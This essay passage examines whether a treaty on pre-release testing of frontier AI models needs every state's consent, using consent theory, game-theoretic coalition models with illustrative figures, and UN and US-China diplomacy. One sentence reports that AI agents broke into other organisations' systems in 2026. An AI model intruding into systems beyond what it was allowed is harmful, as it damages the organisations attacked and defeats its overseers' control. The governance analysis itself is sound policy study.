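The danger comes from the models, though, and the tests are meant to reduce it. If people in J may refuse whatever endangers them, they should be able to refuse the release of an untested model from A. Yet hardly anyone thinks A needs every other state's permission before one of its companies releases a model. A right to refuse tests but not releases protects the developers' states much better than it protects the people in danger.

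The second premise is hard to dispute. Testing rules also affect people outside the states that agree to them. For instance, a developer may delay a release everywhere because one market requires a test. Ordinary treaty law gives outsiders little protection from this. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) gives the example of OPEC, whose members agree on practices that harm most other states without their consent.

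Asking governments for consent is only a rough way of asking the people in danger. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission had no members from civil society or universities, and that critics protested in an open letter. Even if all 193 UN members consented to a testing treaty, many of the people it was meant to protect might have no part in the decision.

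### A say without a veto

The third premise is the weakest. A core group can give outsiders a say without giving any of them a veto. It can publish its drafts, answer objections in writing, admit observers to its meetings and warn every state about dangerous models. If the treaty is open to accession, an outsider can also gain a vote by joining.

Governments that have taken part in such consultations may doubt their value. At the UN's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked how the organisation could give poorer countries real power over AI rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". A group could partly address this concern by giving outsiders enforceable rights, such as an appeal if it refuses them membership. It could also review its rules every two years, with newcomers voting, so that the founders' terms would not be permanent. A late joiner would still start from a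 text that others wrote, but the seven would lose far more if they could have no treaty at all.

Guzman points out that few people would call a domestic government legitimate if every law needed unanimous support. Small groups would have too much power, and anyone who benefited from a bad law could block its repeal. The comparison is imperfect because states are not citizens, and a majority of states may represent a minority of the world's people. One can therefore accept Guzman's point and still deny that most states may bind the rest. The treaty among the seven would bind only themselves, so they don't need to show that a majority may bind other states.

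Guzman wants governments to give more weight to the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals produce, and to expect states to comply with them even without having consented. This goes further than a testing treaty among willing states, which would bind only states that had consented to it.

### When one state's refusal keeps others in danger

A veto also lets a state that creates a risk block rules that would protect people in other states. Guzman imagines a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. Stricter rules would benefit the two countries combined, but the polluter would pay all the costs and get only some of the benefit, so it refuses to consent.

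Requiring every state's consent can block AI testing that would benefit the states as a group. Suppose that testing state A's models before release would cost A 3 units, and would prevent harm worth 1 unit to A and 8 to its neighbours. The states together would gain 6, but A would lose 2. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Testing A's models would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement, so a rule that requires A's consent would block it.

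The neighbours could pay A to agree. If they gave it 4, A would be 2 better off and they would still keep half of their 8. Guzman describes such a bargain in the 1990s, when developing countries accepted stronger protection for patents and copyrights in return for better access to rich countries' markets. He also gives a less flattering account of the same events, in which rich countries made the new rules a condition of joining the WTO and left developing countries little choice. A state might sign in either case, so its signature doesn't show whether it was compensated or pressured.

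Payments become harder to arrange as more states have to agree. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War, and the WTO had 128 members when it began in 1995. If every state must consent to a testing treaty, even a state with no AI developers can ask for payment, though testing would cost it nothing. If only the states that take on duties must consent, that state can no longer charge for its vote, but a state that would take on duties can still bargain over its own participation.

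Some rules benefit every state enough to win nearly universal consent. The Universal Postal Union, which Guzman also discusses, had 192 members when he wrote, because every country wants its letters delivered abroad. Shared methods for testing AI models could be a little like the postal rules, but a duty to submit unreleased models is closer to the pollution case.

### A defence of consent

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends consent. She argues that international law has authority mainly because it helps states act together when they reasonably disagree about what to do, not because they consent to it. But she treats a democratic state's refusal as an exception to that authority, so a rule the state has refused does not morally bind it.

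Besson makes this exception because the world has no democracy above the state, so treating democratic states as equals is the best available way to give their peoples an equal voice. Equal consent also helps small and weak states resist domination by powerful states or coalitions. Sierra Leone, for instance, could withhold consent if a group of rich countries tried to impose their testing rules on it.

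She also requires consent to be free, fair and informed, and says a state cannot use its refusal to escape absolute duties such as the ban on torture. In her view, a state that falls below minimum democratic standards cannot claim the exception. That would rule out some of the governments whose agreement supporters of universal consent most want.

Guzman and others argue that requiring consent is poorly suited to problems that all states share, such as threats to health or the environment. Besson replies that states already have a moral duty to coordinate on such problems, and that a state's institutions can be designed to consider more than its own interests. If she is right, a host state that refused to test its models would have to give other countries a better reason than its developers' profits.

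Besson's argument protects a state that refuses consent but gives it no power over states that consent, so even a strong defence of consent does not support the third premise. The United States could invoke her exception to stay out of a testing treaty, but not to stop Norway and Canada from making one.

Another practical argument for consent is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. Guzman thinks consent does not reliably predict compliance. Many developing countries accepted the patent rules and then complied poorly, and the ban on war crimes is worth having even though armies often break it. A core group still keeps whatever benefit consent brings, because all its members have agreed to the treaty.

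### Consent and sovereignty

Governments often defend consent as a way to protect sovereignty, a state's authority over its own affairs. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) argues that unlimited consent can undermine sovereignty, because every other state has the same unlimited freedom.

Pavel's argument draws on Immanuel Kant's account of people living without a government. They disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin, nobody has the authority to impose an answer, and nobody can be sure that others will respect any boundary. She thinks states face the same problems. State A might say its sovereignty includes deciding when its companies release a model, while State J might say its sovereignty includes protection from the cyberattacks the model makes easier. If each state is bound only by the rules it likes, the dispute can't be resolved.

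She accepts that consent protects states from rules that others impose on them for their own good. This protection makes sense when a government's choice affects only its own citizens, but it is much harder to justify when the choice harms people elsewhere, as the release of a dangerous model could.

Pavel argues that the basic rules must reflect the shared will of all states, so a small group may not fill the gap by imposing its own reading of everyone's rights. Her argument weakens A's claim to complete freedom but gives the seven no authority over A. The seven can make rules for themselves and their markets, but they would go too far if they declared those rules binding on the world.

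### What happens when governments stop waiting

Requiring every state's consent may also fail to protect weaker states, because powerful governments can act in other ways. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined whether states were replacing consent with majority decisions in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that governments were increasingly bypassing it through informal or unilateral measures, in which consent mattered less and some states often ranked clearly above others.

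Besson similarly thinks the main threat to consent comes from outside international law, including from laws that powerful states make alone.

In June 2026, an American order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. A rule requiring every state's consent would not have affected that order, but it would stop seven smaller states from agreeing on tests among themselves.

Supporters of requiring every state's consent can fairly answer that a core group may become another small club that gives orders. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, note Krisch's concern that informal institutions lead to more hierarchy. A published treaty with equal votes and open membership is a better safeguard against this than a private understanding among a few powerful governments. Outsiders would have no vote in either, but they could read the treaty and join it.

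### The effectiveness argument

The other objection is that an agreement may not work if the states that host the developers stay out. Companies there can still release untested models, and those models can harm people inside the group as easily as people outside it.

In a defence of its proposed ban on superintelligence, MIRI accepts that a single reckless project in a state outside the treaty could cancel out the caution of every member. The treaty would slow the most careful countries but not the least careful. Researchers might move to a state outside it, companies might shift forbidden work there, and foreign competitors without safety costs might undercut firms in member states.

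MIRI thinks a treaty could work without every state if its members controlled the supply of chips. But MIRI's plan assumes that the United States and China join early. It is therefore a good answer to the worry that some small country will stay out, but of little use to a group that includes neither the United States nor China.

Read this way, the effectiveness argument supports bringing in the host states, but not requiring every state's consent. J's refusal does not leave any frontier model untested, so waiting for J's consent makes nobody safer.

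### A coalition of four among ten equal states

States that could help may still prefer to let others do the work. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), examining how many states will stay in a treaty when no court or police force can make them.

A simple version of his approach has ten equal states. Whenever a state acts, all ten gain 1, but the state that acted also loses 3.5. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so without a treaty no state acts. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

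Coalition members choose what is best for the coalition as a whole. With three members, each action brings them 3 in total but takes away 3.5, so they do nothing. With four, each action brings them 4, so all four act.

| States that act | Gain for each that acts | Gain for each of the rest | Total gain for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None act | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
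| 10 | 6.5 | None left | 65 |

An agreement with four members is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop acting and the departing member's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero, so no member leaves. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gains 4 without joining and would gain only 1.5 as the fifth member.

A coalition of five breaks up for the same reason. Each member gains 1.5 by staying but would get 4 by being the only one to leave, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to act.

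The outsiders gain eight times as much as the members, and the ten states together get only 40% of what full cooperation would give them. Changing the cost helps only a little. If acting costs 8.5, a coalition of nine is stable, but full cooperation would give each state only 1.5. If acting costs 1.5, full cooperation would give each state 8.5, but only two states will act. Barrett likewise found that treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little.

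The same figures also provide a good argument for requiring every state to join. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten have ratified it, no state can benefit by staying out, because a state that refuses gives up 6.5 and gets nothing.

States that agree to drop a treaty unless every state consents may not keep their word. Suppose one of ten states, J, refuses. The other nine can give up and get nothing, or make a new treaty without J and gain 5.5 each. J can see that they would probably make the new treaty, which would give J 9 without joining. Requiring every state's consent works only if the nine can convince J that they would rather have no treaty than one without J. Even then, a state that expects to lose from the treaty could block it for everyone.

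### Where the model does not fit AI testing

Barrett assumes equal states, but in the testing case A and B host every frontier developer, so their participation matters far more than J's. If J builds a laboratory and no developer gives it a model, J has spent money and produced almost no benefit. We therefore learn little about a testing treaty from the number of members unless we know which states they are.

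The example may also overstate the cost of testing. A government that tests models learns how to protect its own hospitals and power stations, so it may gain from testing even if no other government does it. Britain set up its AI testing institute without waiting for a treaty.

The model also assumes that each action adds the same amount of safety. With frontier AI, one untested model might be enough to cause a disaster. Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), covers problems whose outcome depends on the weakest participant, such as eradicating smallpox, where one country that still had the disease could have reinfected the others.

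Suppose each of the ten states gets a benefit of 10 if all of them act, and nothing otherwise. If only four acted, each would bear a cost of 3.5 and get nothing. But if all ten act, none wants to leave, because leaving would destroy its own benefit too. Each state mainly needs to be confident that the others will do their part. If one state's cost were 12, it would refuse, because it would lose 2 by acting. The other nine could afford to pay it that 2, since each of them gains 6.5.

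The real situation probably lies between these cases. Suppose each state's untested models have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and good tests cut that to 2%. If neither state tests, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 19%. If both test, it is about 4%, and if only A does, about 12%. A's tests alone therefore achieve almost half of the possible reduction in risk, even though one model from B could still cause a disaster.

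If A's caution made B more reckless, B's risk would have to rise from 10% to about 17% to cancel the benefit of A's tests. A long pause by A's developers might raise it that much, but a few weeks of testing before each release probably would not. The numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones, but they show why partial coverage can be worth having.

A group that includes neither host is in a weak position. If neither A nor B tests, the chance of disaster stays at 19%, except for any reduction the group can achieve by testing released models and setting conditions for its own markets.

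### Penalties for outsiders

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy for free riding. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 countries and regions, the only stable coalitions without a penalty cut emissions very little. A small tariff brought in many more members, though it worked less well when the agreed carbon price was very high.

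In the ten-state example, a member that leaves a large coalition avoids its cost of 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own action, for a net gain of 2.5. A penalty above 2.5 makes leaving worse than staying, so all ten states can cooperate.

A small group may be unable to impose a penalty that large. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's gain by 0.4. Four members can impose a penalty of 1.6, which reduces an outsider's gain from 4 to 2.4, still more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. Eight members can impose a penalty of 3.2, which reduces an outsider's gain from 8 to 4.8, less than the 5.5 it would get by joining. Penalties are therefore much more effective for completing a large coalition than for starting a small one.

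For AI, the size of the members' combined market matters more than their number, and the members would suffer too if they lost access to some of the best models. Nordhaus wanted states to amend trade law to allow his tariffs and forbid retaliation against the club. A testing group that only bars untested models has a better legal case than one that taxes everything an outsider sells.

### Rival blocs or a growing group

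A group of willing states might make worldwide agreement harder, even if the group works well. The Indian Express commentary warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and encourage China to set up a parallel bloc with its own standards. China would have partners for such a bloc, since developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on its open-weight models, and it has founded an AI organisation in Shanghai.

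If two blocs formed, developers might choose the one with easier tests, each bloc might reject the other's certificates, and testers might stop passing on warnings. A government that had invested years in one system would also be slow to give it up.

Supporters of small groups reply that such groups often grow. The world trade system and the ozone treaty did, but the United States was a founder of both. Well over a hundred states have joined the landmine ban, but the United States, China and Russia never have.

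Barrett's model helps explain the difference. Outsiders have little reason to join a group if they get its main benefit for free, as they would if a testing group's tests made models safer everywhere. Members of the trade system got access to markets that they could deny to others. A testing group would grow faster if it also offered benefits only to members, such as certificates accepted in every member's market, training for their testers and confidential results.

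States may not have to choose one side, which is another reason to question the fear of rival blocs. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 policy documents on AI from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It found that these bodies had the same main priorities and often pursued similar aims with different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, Asia-Pacific economies tested rules in controlled trials, while the African Union promised data that better represents Africans. ASEAN worked with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time.

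Turobov and colleagues conclude that different systems can work together without identical rules. This is encouraging, but the documents they studied mostly record what governments intend and do not cover tests of frontier models. Two governments can both want to prevent biological attacks and still disagree about whether a particular model is safe to release. Even so, a core group that accepted equally reliable tests from outside the group, including Chinese tests, would give Beijing less reason to build a separate system.

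Even without a core group, there might not be a single worldwide system, because China already has its own organisation. Governments can support both the core group and China's organisation, as Kazakhstan's president has, provided that neither bars its members from joining the other.

### Do the rules need China and the United States first?

The Indian Express commentary argues that a regime for verifying the most capable systems cannot succeed without China, which it calls the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. It cites the history of rules for cyberspace as evidence. A UN group of experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The group deadlocked in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed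 the norms in 2021.

The commentary concludes from this history that rivals have to take part if everyone is to accept a norm, but that a ten-year process is far too slow for AI. The cyber norms are also still voluntary, even though all the main powers took part in the talks. China's participation would be very valuable, but the record gives little reason to delay everything until it agrees. The commentary proposes that middle powers build a system that both superpowers can join later.

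Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, the two governments could do more by themselves than a large group could without them. They made a small start after their presidents met in September 2026, agreeing on a way to tell each other about AI incidents and planning further talks.

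But even if mutual restraint is rational, holding back alone may be a bad idea, so each of the two powers needs evidence that the other is holding back. Other states can help before the two reach a deal, for example by developing tests that both would trust. A bilateral deal might also leave other states without access to the results. If the seven have a treaty and working laboratories by then, they will have something to offer the two powers and a better claim to take part.

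A third approach starts with American support and leaves China for later. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written after the 2025 summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that any realistic cooperation needs the United States, and that focusing narrowly on the security of the most advanced models is the best way to win its support. Britain and the United States would develop their joint testing first and then include allies. Singapore, or another country on good terms with both sides, could help build a common understanding with China.

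That plan would give testers access to unreleased American models, which the seven cannot arrange by themselves. Its weakness became clear in 2026, when Washington asked developers to keep new models from Britain, the plan's first partner. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought a serious incident might make governments more willing to act. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, but the White House responded to the wider debate in September with a voluntary accord. States that wait for American leadership may not get a binding rule for a long time.

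### Agreement among 193 states

Some governments would prefer to work through the United Nations, where every state has a seat. Annalena Baerbock, president of its General Assembly, said at the Geneva summit that agreement among the 193 members was "almost impossible" and that states could never build the UN again today. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, thought binding global rules on AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. According to Stokel-Walker, he instead expected national rules with worldwide effects and company policies that apply to users wherever they live.

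If opponents of the rule are right, requiring every state's consent would in practice prevent any binding treaty on testing. The states that host the developers would keep making the decisions, and most of the other governments whose consent the rule was meant to respect would have no influence.

Defenders of the UN can best reply that its members can agree on smaller things, and that a text from a universal body carries more weight with countries that distrust Western clubs. Bilel Jamoussi, of the standards bureau at the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), considers technical standards the most practical place to start. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it describes as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. A group of states could make such a standard compulsory for its members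 by writing it into its own treaty.

But whoever writes a benchmark helps decide which models count as safe, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's work on evaluation. A core group that wants to use the resulting standards should send its own testers to the meetings, where China's testers already take part.
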